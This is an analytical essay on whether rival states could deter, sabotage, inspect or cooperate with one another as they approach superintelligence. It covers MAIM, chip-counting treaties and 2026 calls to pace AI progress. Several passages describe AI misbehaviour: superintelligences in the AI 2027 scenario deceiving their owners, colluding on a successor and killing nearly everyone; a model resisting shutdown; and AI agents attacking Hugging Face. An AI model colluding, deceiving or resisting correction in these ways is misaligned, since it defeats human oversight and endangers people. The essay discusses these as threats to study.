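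A leader might need only a few days to attack a rival's computers, if it had already prepared a way in, but far longer to build new missile defences. The gap between two arrivals could therefore be too short to matter in a war fought with factories and missiles, but long enough to matter in one fought with software. Informational MAD concerns war fought with software, so it would require the smallest gap.

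The rivals might not know whether they had arrived together. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that the United States and China could each miss important progress by the other, or mistake normal activity for a threat. A country that was level with its rival might think it was a week behind and feel it had to act before the gap widened.

Like Armstrong and colleagues' public-information model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that rivals are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level. If so, the rivals most likely to arrive together would also have taken the least care, and each would have to trust its safety to an AI it had rushed to finish.

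### Could the rivals make a deal?

Rivals who arrive together might prefer to divide the benefits. Suppose they are competing for something worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 30 to each of them. Any division that gives both more than 30 is better than fighting, so both could accept many different deals. If superintelligence creates enormous wealth, even the smaller share could make a country far richer than it is today.

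The deal is hard to keep when power shifts. Suppose one side expects that by next week it will have an 80% chance of winning a fight. Fighting would then be worth 60 to it and nothing to its rival. The weaker side might accept almost any offer next week, but it can still get 30 by fighting today. The stronger side could promise a generous share, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. Such a shift might take years at today's speed, leaving time to renegotiate, but it could happen within days during an intelligence explosion.

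*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states could reduce this problem by guaranteeing to each other that their AI development wouldn't significantly change the balance of power. Controls built into AI hardware could help support these guarantees. The guarantees would have to be in place before either side pulled ahead, and each side would need to trust that the other's superintelligence couldn't defeat the controls.

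The rivals could also agree to build one AI that served them both. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy describe a result by the AI researcher Andrew Critch about a machine whose two owners have different goals and make different predictions. For the deal to be as good as possible for both, by their own expectations, the machine must gradually give more weight to the goals of the owner whose predictions turn out better, which each owner accepts because each expects to be right.

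If the owners start with equal weight and something happens that the first thought 80% likely and the second 40%, the first owner's weight rises to two thirds. A second such event raises it to four fifths. An equal partnership could therefore become very unequal without either side breaking the agreement. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy worry that one side might feed the other false information to make this happen, so the partners would still have reason to spy on and deceive each other.

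### What if the AIs make the deal?

Everything so far assumes that the superintelligences do what their owners want. *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional scenario, shows how two rivals could avoid war and still lose everything. In its "race" ending, the United States and China have both built large numbers of advanced weapons by 2029. Their AIs help them negotiate what looks like a peace agreement.

The real agreement is between the two superintelligences, neither of which shares its owner's goals. They create a joint successor, Consensus-1, which inherits goals from both. In 2030, as the robot economy spreads into the areas where people live, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons and kills almost everyone. The two AIs settle their rivalry peacefully, as people who hope for stable deterrence would want, but the settlement doesn't help humans.

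In the other ending, the leading company slows down, discovers that its most capable model is pursuing its own goals, and shuts it down. The company then builds AI systems that are easier to understand. After a series of compromises, countries join a largely federal world government.

*AI 2027* is a story, so it provides no evidence about how likely either ending is. *AI 2027 Response* doubts that two AIs could agree so easily on a successor, because an AI's values may be spread throughout the system and neither AI might know how to transfer them to a new one. The essay suggests that the two might fight, or hold a kind of lottery to decide which of them to eliminate. A lottery has the same weakness as a deal between governments, because the loser would have a strong reason to break its promise.

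In the more recent scenario with three American companies, the model that the leading company shuts down in the second ending of *AI 2027* resists instead. In a comment on the scenario, a reader of the AI Futures Project blog agrees that the AIs would be under pressure to cooperate with each other, but doubts that people would still be in control at the end. The reader thinks an AI that enforces a treaty between governments would have the real power, whatever the treaty said.

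Having several AIs could also help their owners, because one AI might gain by exposing another's plans. But an AI that reports a rival's plot may draw attention to its own. If the AIs understood each other better than people understood any of them, they would probably find it easier to make deals among themselves.

### What if there are more than two powers?

More than two countries or companies might arrive close together. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers what would happen if several powers then coexisted. He thinks such a world might not last, because a later technology could still give one of them a decisive strategic advantage, or they might gradually unite by treaty. So if nobody wins the intelligence explosion outright, who ends up in charge could still be decided later.

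A small yearly risk becomes large over a long period. If deterrence between two powers has a 1% chance of failing each year, it has about a 63% chance of failing within a century. Five powers form ten pairs, so if each pair had the same independent risk, the chance of at least one failure would reach about 63% in ten years.

In reality, how any two countries treat each other also depends on their other rivals. A country that attacked one rival would weaken itself against the others, which could make everyone more cautious. But a victim with four suspects would find it harder to know who had attacked it, and two powers might join forces to disarm a third.

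The powers might also try to end their rivalry by letting a single AI make the central decisions for all their societies. According to *The Singleton Paradox*, such an AI might bring a world without war, but the attempt to create it could start a catastrophic war between those who already had one and those still trying to build one.

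## Can rivals deter each other before either arrives?

Rivals could also try to stop each other from reaching superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, so it has a reason not to try.

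States may want to deter a rival from building superintelligence because the rival could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and the AI itself could threaten them if it doesn't. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully wouldn't help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia. Even a country's allies would have reason to object to its project, because an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger them too.

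In Tan's model, a state that fears coming second can only try to come first. MAIM gives it another choice, which is to wreck the leader's project. Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder:

1. **Spying** to find out what the rival is building and where.
2. **Covert sabotage**, in which hackers or insiders quietly spoil the training of a model.
3. **Open cyberattacks** that visibly disrupt the project.
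4. **Physical attacks** on data centres.
5. **Wider hostilities**, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would start with milder actions, which would give its rival several chances to back down. To keep the standoff stable, governments would tell each other what they would respond to and how. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few people, and look for ways to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

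### How it differs from mutually assured destruction

Under MAIM, a country attacks a rival's AI project while it is still under way, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also expect less of MAIM than people expect of MAD, because it only has to hold for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

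In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford objects that MAIM lacks features that make MAD work, such as a clear line that nobody may cross. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt that retaliation would be reliable or that victims would know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't depend on either, because a company whose training runs keep failing has less reason to continue, whoever is responsible.

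This is a good answer, but it lacks the feature of MAD that made nuclear rivals patient. Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, points out that nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of MAD because it relies on a constant threat to strike first.

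MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a recommendation, which makes some of the debate confusing. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the forecast as great powers using force to stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. The recommendation is to make this behaviour more orderly. Hendrycks and Khoja can therefore agree with critics that sabotage is dangerous and still argue that states will do it.

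### Could either side see what the other is doing?

A state can only sabotage a project it knows about. In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest to watch but may not reveal how close a rival is. Better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model for much less than American companies spent on comparable systems, and its release in January 2025 surprised officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations.

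A government could also wrongly conclude that a rival is preparing for superintelligence. American officials might do so if China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud-computing service. Chinese spies would have to follow at least a dozen American companies, and American spies would have to work in a more closed society. Each government might spread false information to look less advanced than it was. A spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it, so the rival could easily mistake monitoring for theft.

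Warnings from even very good intelligence analysts would often be false alarms if real bids for superintelligence were rare. The table shows how likely a warning is to be correct if a government's analysts recognise 90% of real bids.

| Chance that the rival is making a bid | Warning is correct if 10% of harmless projects cause a false alarm | Warning is correct if 1% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 48% |
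| 5% | 32% | 83% |
| 20% | 69% | 96% |

Whether a state would act on a doubtful warning depends on what it stands to lose. Suppose it would lose 100 if a rival succeeded, and sabotage would certainly stop the project but lead to a conflict in which the state lost 10. Sabotage is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a real bid is above 10%. A state that received a warning with a 32% chance of being correct would sabotage the project, although about two thirds of such sabotage would hit a harmless project. If the loss from conflict were 40, the state would wait for better evidence.

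Arnold fears this combination of enormous stakes and poor information. He describes a spiral in which each side tries to attack first because it expects the other to attack on suspicion of a breakthrough.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They are right that spies would misread AI projects with or without a deterrence policy. But a policy can make those mistakes more dangerous, because a president who has publicly promised to sabotage any bid for superintelligence will find it harder to ignore a doubtful warning.

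The defenders of MAIM also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this circular, because a state can't reliably tell whether its rival has done anything that justifies sabotage until inspectors arrive. It might have to threaten harmless projects, or things unrelated to AI, to get inspectors in. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with spying and move on to inspections once both sides want to avoid the dangers of relying on spies.

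### When should a state strike?

Hendrycks has suggested a trigger: thousands of AIs doing AI research without people. He and Khoja call this an "intelligence recursion" and distinguish it from today's research, which people do with AI's help.

MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the line that a rival must not cross. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, the other side must be able to see when it does, and both must understand where the line is. MIRI thinks fully automated research is a poor place to draw the line because a decisive weapon may follow soon after, so a state would have to notice and respond extremely quickly.

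A project could also approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. For example, the share of Anthropic's research that Claude led grew quickly in 2026, but none of the work was fully autonomous. A foreign government watching this would struggle to decide when sabotage was justified. It could not ban only the dangerous kind of progress, because a model that is better at programming is probably also better at AI research. Developers can make a model much more capable after its main training, so a test during training may miss abilities it gains later.

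How serious this is depends on the speed of the explosion. David Abecassis, another critic, has argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, which would leave plenty of time to interfere. OpenAI needed about a week to discover that its models had probably attacked Hugging Face. A foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company, so a few weeks would leave it very little time to notice and interfere, but a year might be enough.

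Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that the line has to be precise. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has used one to bring down the American power grid. Courts likewise enforce laws with imprecise standards, such as the requirement to act "reasonably". If a rival misunderstood the line on AI, another state could use minor sabotage early on to warn it that it had gone too far.

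The power grid is an imperfect comparison. An attacker knows it is attacking a grid, and the victim notices when the power fails, but a company might automate its research gradually without anyone in its government deciding to make a bid for dominance. Vague threats also may not be what protected the grid, because rivals may have had little to gain from attacking it in peacetime.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Factories and data centres are easier to monitor than research methods, and stopping there would leave a wide margin for error. But it would also delay many benefits of AI. The United States already has the chips and data centres, so its rivals would have to force it to give something up, which is usually harder than persuading a country not to take a new step.

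### What if sabotage only causes a delay?

Sabotage may not do enough damage to make a state abandon its project. Developers watch their training runs closely and can restore an earlier copy of a model if someone corrupts it. MIRI gives the example of Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Even that successful attack probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached.

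MIRI's essay also draws on exercises in which people play the governments and companies in an AI race. The American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects. This slowed both sides, but the essayist had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes stopped AI development altogether. A handful of games is weak evidence, but the result is plausible, and sabotage that slowed both sides equally would not change who arrived first.

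A very large prize makes deterrence by sabotage harder. Suppose a project costs $100 billion and its government thinks superintelligence would be worth $10 trillion. A government that cared only about expected value would go ahead if the project had more than a 1% chance of surviving sabotage, so sabotage would have to work more than 99% of the time to deter it. A cautious government might give up sooner, and MIRI accepts that such caution helps the case for MAIM.

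Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller raised a related objection in 2025. A state threatened with sabotage has little reason to give up its project, because the worst it risks by continuing is losing the project anyway. To change that, its rival would also have to threaten something more valuable, which would mean escalating from sabotage towards war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. The state would have to spend money and effort on protection, leaving less for research. It might choose safer methods if rivals reserved their most severe threats for automated research. If it ignored repeated warnings, everyone else would have better evidence of what it intended. These are real benefits, but they make MAIM better at slowing a race than at preventing one.

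### Can a project be hidden or protected?

The most advanced AI projects are hard to hide because they need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja add that many companies have poor security, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could fix some of these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and might make it fall behind its rivals.

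Mazarr and his colleagues consider the threat much less credible. An attacker would have to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country, which they say neither the United States nor China could do without nuclear weapons.

In the debate over deterrence, one side is thinking about damaging a single company's project and the other about disabling a whole country's AI industry. The first is much easier, but it may not achieve much because the top companies are so close in progress. If China ruined the leading American company's project, another American company might reach the same point within a couple of months.

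Hendrycks and his colleagues don't want states to protect their projects so heavily that rivals panic, but they also want to prevent terrorists from getting hold of dangerous AI. Security that keeps thieves away from a company's models also keeps saboteurs away. Governments would somehow have to secure projects against criminals and terrorists while leaving them open to sabotage by the world's best intelligence services. Mueller notes that this would be especially difficult in the United States, where many private companies own the hardware and the models.

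### Would an attack stay small?

Even minor sabotage could start a larger conflict. Mazarr and his colleagues warned that MAIM might produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's research for signs of danger and often misreading them. The threat of sabotage could also speed up a race. A state that expects to be sabotaged has a reason to finish building a superintelligence before that happens, since the superintelligence might be able to prevent the sabotage.

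Threatening to sabotage an attacker's own AI project in return may not deter it. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller compares the exchange to chess, where a player gladly gives up a rook to take a queen. A country losing the race would willingly sacrifice its own weaker AI industry to ruin the leader's. To deter it, the leader would have to threaten something worse. A saboteur that expected to remain anonymous wouldn't fear retaliation, although attacks small enough to hide will often do less damage.

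Hendrycks and Khoja reply to critics that a bid for total dominance is the aggressive act, and that sabotage is a form of self-defence. International law may not support this argument. Mueller notes that a country may be allowed to strike first when an attack is about to happen, but usually not when it merely expects to be weaker later. Hendrycks and Khoja expect opinion to change as governments come to understand the danger.

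They also argue that without milder options, a state might go straight to war. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting other countries' projects or stealing their models. This is a good argument for an escalation ladder, because leaders facing an emergency should have choices between doing nothing and firing missiles. But the other side has to recognise a small attack as small. If the power failed at several data centres during a crisis over Taiwan, American officials might take it for the start of a war.

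### Would a faster race be steadier?

Arguments about MAIM concentrate on the final months before superintelligence. Sarah Kreps is more worried about the years of uncertainty before AGI. She draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who described how one state's efforts to protect itself can frighten another, especially when the other can't tell whether those efforts are defensive. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and limits, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Kreps expects AI to be harder to judge than nuclear forces, because nobody can count it the way they can count missiles.

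Her solution is to get through the uncertain period faster and more openly. Companies and governments would share information such as test results and how much computing power they use, so that others could follow their progress, without publishing their code. AGI could then help prevent wars. Before ordering a blockade, for example, a government could ask an AGI how the other side would probably interpret it. Rival countries could run their own systems but agree on common ways to test them, so that they had similar expectations about what would lead to war.

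A shorter race leaves less time for something to go wrong. If uncertainty brings a 2% chance of war each year, the chance of war is about 33% over 20 years and about 10% over five. But hurrying could make each year more dangerous. If the yearly risk rose to 8%, a five-year race would be about as dangerous as a 20-year race at 2%.

Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. If Chan and colleagues are right that an intelligence explosion is probably getting close, going faster would save much less time than she expects.

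Kreps's argument depends mostly on openness. A fast race in secret would be more frightening than a slow one that everyone could watch. She acknowledges that a country that opens up could suffer if its rival doesn't, and that China might prefer secrecy. Openness also can't remove the danger when a state's fears are correct. It would have stopped the United States from attacking a harmless Chinese cloud service, but it could show a government clearly that it was about to lose.

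### What if leaders believe something false?

Mueller argues that the race would lead to war only if it gave leaders a reason to attack and deterrence then failed. Both conditions depend on what leaders believe about AGI, even if those beliefs are wrong. Fearon may be right that AGI couldn't disarm a nuclear power, but that wouldn't protect a country whose rival believed AGI could disarm it. American beliefs about Soviet missiles before 1961 show how large such errors can be.

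Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites MAIM as an example of hype about what military AI could do. Mueller advises the United States, while it leads the race, not to exaggerate AGI's military power, but companies trying to attract investors have good reasons to ignore him. His advice is also risky, because if the danger turns out to be real, governments that have heard only reassuring predictions will be less prepared.

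He doesn't think an attack is inevitable. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work and then copy it, in which case sabotaging them would be counterproductive. Its leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company. More generally, countries often fear and dislike each other without going to war.

Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on AI projects into three groups:

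- **Denial** means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A country can defend, hide or reinforce its data centres and keep spare capacity elsewhere. It has to pay for most of this in advance, and the attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected. Denial also works poorly against a cheap cyberattack, because even a small chance of success may make one worth trying.
- **Punishment** means threatening to retaliate. The United States and China already have the forces for this, so it may cost less. It deters a missile strike better than an attack that nobody can trace. A precise threat is more believable, but it also tells the rival how far it can safely go.
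- **Reassurance** means making peace more attractive. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders thought their other choices were worse. Countries could share technology or be more open about their intentions. Such arrangements work best when the benefits continue only as long as both sides behave.

The remedies can interfere with one another. A country that protects its data centres can't also leave them exposed to reassure its rivals, and sharing technology may help a rival attack. Mueller therefore favours steps that make a country safer without threatening anyone, such as keeping spare capacity and getting better at tracing cyberattacks.

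### Protection instead of sabotage

Two RAND proposals build on these ideas. Mazarr's "Resilient Equilibrium" is close to the reverse of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and would watch the other's progress closely. Both would also strengthen their data centres, infrastructure and emergency services so that no surprise attack could disable them or prevent them from retaliating.

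Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy would make the AI industry more resilient. It draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. A country whose AI industry could survive an attack would be a less tempting target and would have less reason to strike first out of fear.

These proposals reduce the danger of an attack, but they don't stop anyone from building superintelligence. Mazarr accepts this because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, and to take years to change the balance of power. If so, no single moment would justify a preventive war. He worries more about a series of smaller emergencies, including ones in which AI causes harm on its own. The attack on Hugging Face was an emergency of this kind.

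Whether resilience or sabotage is the better policy depends largely on how fast an explosion would be. If it were as fast as Davidson and Houlden think likely, and the progress turned quickly into military power, a follower that kept a promise not to interfere would lose. If factories and weapons took years to catch up with the software, Mazarr's approach would be safer, because nobody would have to start a conflict over an uncertain warning. If a superintelligence escaped its owner's control, resilience would help only by making societies somewhat better at surviving the damage.

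### Does the standoff exist?

No government appears to have publicly adopted MAIM as policy. Mazarr finds that neither the United States nor China seems to think about the race this way. American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there. According to most reports, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

The standoff could exist even without a policy. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies and military hackers routinely prepare to spy on and disrupt rivals' technology. The lowest steps of the ladder are secret, so some sabotage could already have happened without the public knowing. MIRI still asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has seen threats or sabotage intended to stop AI progress. One answer is that governments don't yet expect anyone to gain a decisive advantage soon.

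Discovering sabotage would show that states were willing to attack each other's projects, but not that the threat of attack changed what the other side did, which is what deterrence means. A government that delayed automated research or accepted inspections because it feared sabotage would be better evidence. An official warning that named automated AI research as a reason to act would also be some evidence, particularly if the other side changed its plans afterwards.

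So far, the companies' behaviour suggests that they are not deterred. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say that most leading AI companies are planning for an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks wants the threat of sabotage to prevent fully automated research, yet the companies discuss their plans for it in public. They would probably be more discreet if they expected a foreign government to attack them for pursuing it.

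## Could rivals agree to slow down or to arrive together?

In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong argued that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but that an AI treaty would be harder to make work. States have learned to live with new nuclear powers, because deterrence has held and the older nuclear powers protect their allies. An AI that could start an intelligence explosion would endanger every state as soon as somebody built it, through either an accident or its owner's military dominance.

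One difficulty with an agreement to slow down was that each advance in AI brings economic and humanitarian benefits, so governments would have had to give up a great deal to avoid a danger that looked distant and speculative. AI research was also hard for outsiders to see. A nuclear weapon requires rare radioactive materials and large, specialised equipment, while AI research required only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have had to watch scientists and machines throughout every country that signed. Finally, other states can punish a country for breaking a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly went through an intelligence explosion might be too powerful to punish.

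AI has become more useful since then, which makes it harder to restrict, but the attack on Hugging Face has made its dangers seem closer. The biggest change is in what outsiders can see.

### Can outsiders see an AI project now?

The leading projects now depend on data centres that are hard to hide and full of advanced chips that only a few factories can make. Governments could therefore count the chips as they leave the factory and track where they go, whereas in 2011 there was nothing comparable to count.

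The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more skeptical. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, they argue that AI lacks the choke points of technologies that depend on rare materials or special factories. Their evidence is that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek kept producing competitive models after the United States restricted chip sales. But DeepSeek's founder said the chip bans were his company's main problem, so chips still seem to be a choke point that can slow a country down, even if it can't stop it.

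Inspectors who counted every chip in a country could still miss much of the computing power it uses, because its companies can rent chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips this way. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies headquartered in the United States are exempt.

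Counting China's chips may also get harder. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips it could legally buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If China catches up, other governments will no longer be able to work out how many chips it has from their own sales records, so a treaty based on counting chips would be easier to set up now than later.

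### What would inspectors have to find?

Even a perfect count of chips wouldn't show how they were being used. The same data centre can be used to run a chatbot for customers, train a larger model or run thousands of AI researchers, and an intelligence explosion driven by better software might not need new buildings. Inspectors would also have to know what the chips were being used for, and whether anyone had copied a powerful model to a site they didn't know about.

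The projects that a treaty would need to detect would also get smaller. Cunningham and colleagues assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms triples each year. At that rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, as a newer estimate suggests, the same run would need 1,000 chips after two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered fairly ordinary data centres. A treaty would probably slow this trend, because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, but it wouldn't stop it.

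Inspectors must find a secret project before the cheating side finishes it. The table shows the chance that a project stays hidden until it is finished, if inspectors have the same chance of finding it each month.

| Chance of finding the project each month | Cheat needs 2 months | Cheat needs 6 months | Cheat needs 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 53% | 28% |
| 30% | 49% | 12% | 1% |
| 50% | 25% | 2% | 0.02% |

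Suppose that, compared with keeping the treaty, a side that cheats gains 10 if its secret project succeeds and loses 5 if it is caught. Cheating is then the better choice if the project has more than a one in three chance of staying hidden. Inspectors with a 30% chance of finding the project each month would deter a six-month project but not a two-month one. If the gain from success were 100, cheating would be the better choice whenever the chance of staying hidden was above about 5%, and the same inspectors would not deter the six-month project either.

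A treaty therefore has a much better chance if it stops everyone well short of an intelligence explosion. This supports MIRI's proposal to set limits on chips and data centres rather than on automated research. Stopping early would also help with Shulman and Armstrong's problem of punishment, because a cheat caught a year before an intelligence explosion is still weak enough to punish. If inspectors caught it only a week before, its rivals might have no choice but sabotage, as under MAIM.

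Leaders also have to believe the inspectors. A president who hears that China may have a hidden project might not wait for proof, because restarting American research would take months. Frequent false alarms could destroy a treaty even if neither side had broken it.

### Would inspections give away too much?

Vaynman and Volpe think the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections would reveal too many secrets. The International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's tanks and aircraft, because nuclear technology is separate from most of the economy and the armed forces. AI is becoming part of nearly everything, so inspectors checking how a country used it might need to see its algorithms, its training data and the systems that contain AI, which could expose trade secrets and military weaknesses.

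Civilian and military AI can also be almost identical, so one is easy to disguise as the other. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control. They think it would prevent agreement even between countries that both wanted one.

This is a convincing objection to a treaty that bans particular military uses. It is less convincing against a limit on total computing power, because inspectors wouldn't need to know which chips were military. They could compare the number of chips with the electricity a site used. They might also use controls built into the chips to measure how much computing a project had done without seeing its code. But each side would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the hardware, and a country might still refuse to let foreigners count the chips its army depends on.

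A limit on computing power makes a sprint slower and easier to notice, so each side has less reason to fear that the other is about to start one, although the benefit of coming first is as large as before.

### Building superintelligence together

In a joint project, rivals would build one superintelligence together, so no member would come second. The project could take as long as it needed, provided nobody outside it was close behind. Shulman and Armstrong hoped that an agreement would allow stricter precautions and let all the powers share the benefits.

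The members of a joint project would have to decide where to put the system. If it were in one country, that country's government could seize it. If each member had a complete copy, any of them could leave and carry on alone, having learned everything the others knew. They might design the system to run only when all of them agreed, but a superintelligence would be good at helping one member get around this restriction.

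Joining a project doesn't guarantee an equal place in it either, as Britain's seven-year wait for its own bomb after the Manhattan Project showed.

A joint project that succeeded could also be dangerous. Katzke and Futerman worried that the few people in charge of a national superintelligence could carry out a coup. The directors of a joint project might be able to seize power over the whole world, and there would be no rival project to stop them or to reveal that their AI was misbehaving. The members could make a coup harder by requiring directors from different countries to approve important decisions, but this might leave the project unable to decide anything in an emergency.

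A smaller group of countries could pursue a joint project that excludes a rival. Karl Mueller suggests in the Perry World House and RAND collection that a multinational project might reassure Beijing even if China were excluded, as long as Beijing thought America's allies would restrain it. That reassurance seems weak, because most of those allies depend on the United States for their defence, and China would still face a superintelligence it had no part in controlling.

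### Promising to share the gains

Rivals could keep separate projects and promise that whoever won would share the benefits. This makes coming second less frightening, which is why a large enough share for the follower removes the "suicide region" in Tan's model. But wealth is easier to share than power, and a country that feared domination wouldn't feel much safer because it had been promised some of the winner's wealth.

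The winner could also break the promise. To address this, the leader could share its models during the race, so that the follower receives something before it has to trust anyone. But the leader can stop sharing at any time. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended entirely for several weeks that year because of American export controls. Since even Anthropic's own customers can lose access, China would be unwise to rely on it.

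If the leader shared everything, the two sides might arrive together. Neither would need to fear the other arriving alone, but they would be in the close race that Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous, and either might try to get ahead at the last moment. Bringing rivals level is therefore risky without some limit on how fast they go afterwards.

### An AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe want to give up on controlling AI itself and focus on keeping its military uses recognisable. They expect AI to make those uses harder to recognise. A crewless cargo ship could carry missile launchers and look like any other merchant vessel, and an army could convert crop-monitoring drones to look for soldiers.

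They argue that governments can choose to keep such things distinct. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel so they could lift heavy loads. These choices made it much easier to tell a weapon from a rocket carrying a satellite, though nobody made them for arms control.

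Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Members might put a digital watermark on military AI, run it on separate hardware and networks, and build it so that people could check the reasons for its decisions. They would audit one another and refuse to supply military AI to countries that didn't follow the rules. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and kept India from buying sensitive technology until 2008.

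Companies might join an agreement for commercial reasons. The American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because companies outside it stood to lose up to $600 million a year in sales. AI companies want government contracts, so they would probably accept a watermark requirement in exchange. They would be much more reluctant to accept a limit on how quickly their models improve, because their business is selling better models.

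The cartel would do little to reduce the incentive to be first. A company could go through an intelligence explosion using only civilian models without breaking the cartel's rules about weapons. Vaynman and Volpe also state in a note that the cartel works only if the first country to reach AGI does not gain a massive advantage that would let it eliminate its adversaries. Any secret lead must also be short and limited, or the temptation to cheat would be too great. They expect these conditions to hold because they think rivals will reach each milestone at about the same time.

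Their cartel could thus work only if a small lead isn't decisive, though countries would need an agreement more if it were. The cartel could still give rivals some practice at inspecting one another. The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as a way to keep commercial competition fair and only later began trying to limit the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories soon passed 1,200. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

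The letter's signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argue that no company or country can do so alone. People in a stag hunt would be expected to say this, and so many signatures make it harder to claim that everyone in the industry wants to race. But signing required very little sacrifice, and the signatories kept working.

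Six weeks later Dario Amodei went further. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was worried that AI had begun to help build its successors, and that a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face could do far more harm. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

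1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's.

Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could solve part of the verification problem among American companies, because they would see how the chips were used as well as how many there were. It is hard to imagine extending the arrangement to China, because an evaluator from a rival country with an employee's access to a leading company would be well placed to steal its methods.

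The second step may need the government's help. Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging", presumably because competitors can break competition law by agreeing to hold back their products.

Elon Musk endorsed the essay too, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow. Companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. This might prevent some misuse, but it wouldn't delay an intelligence explosion, which could happen entirely inside a company. Secrecy would also make it harder for rivals to tell how far ahead the leader was.

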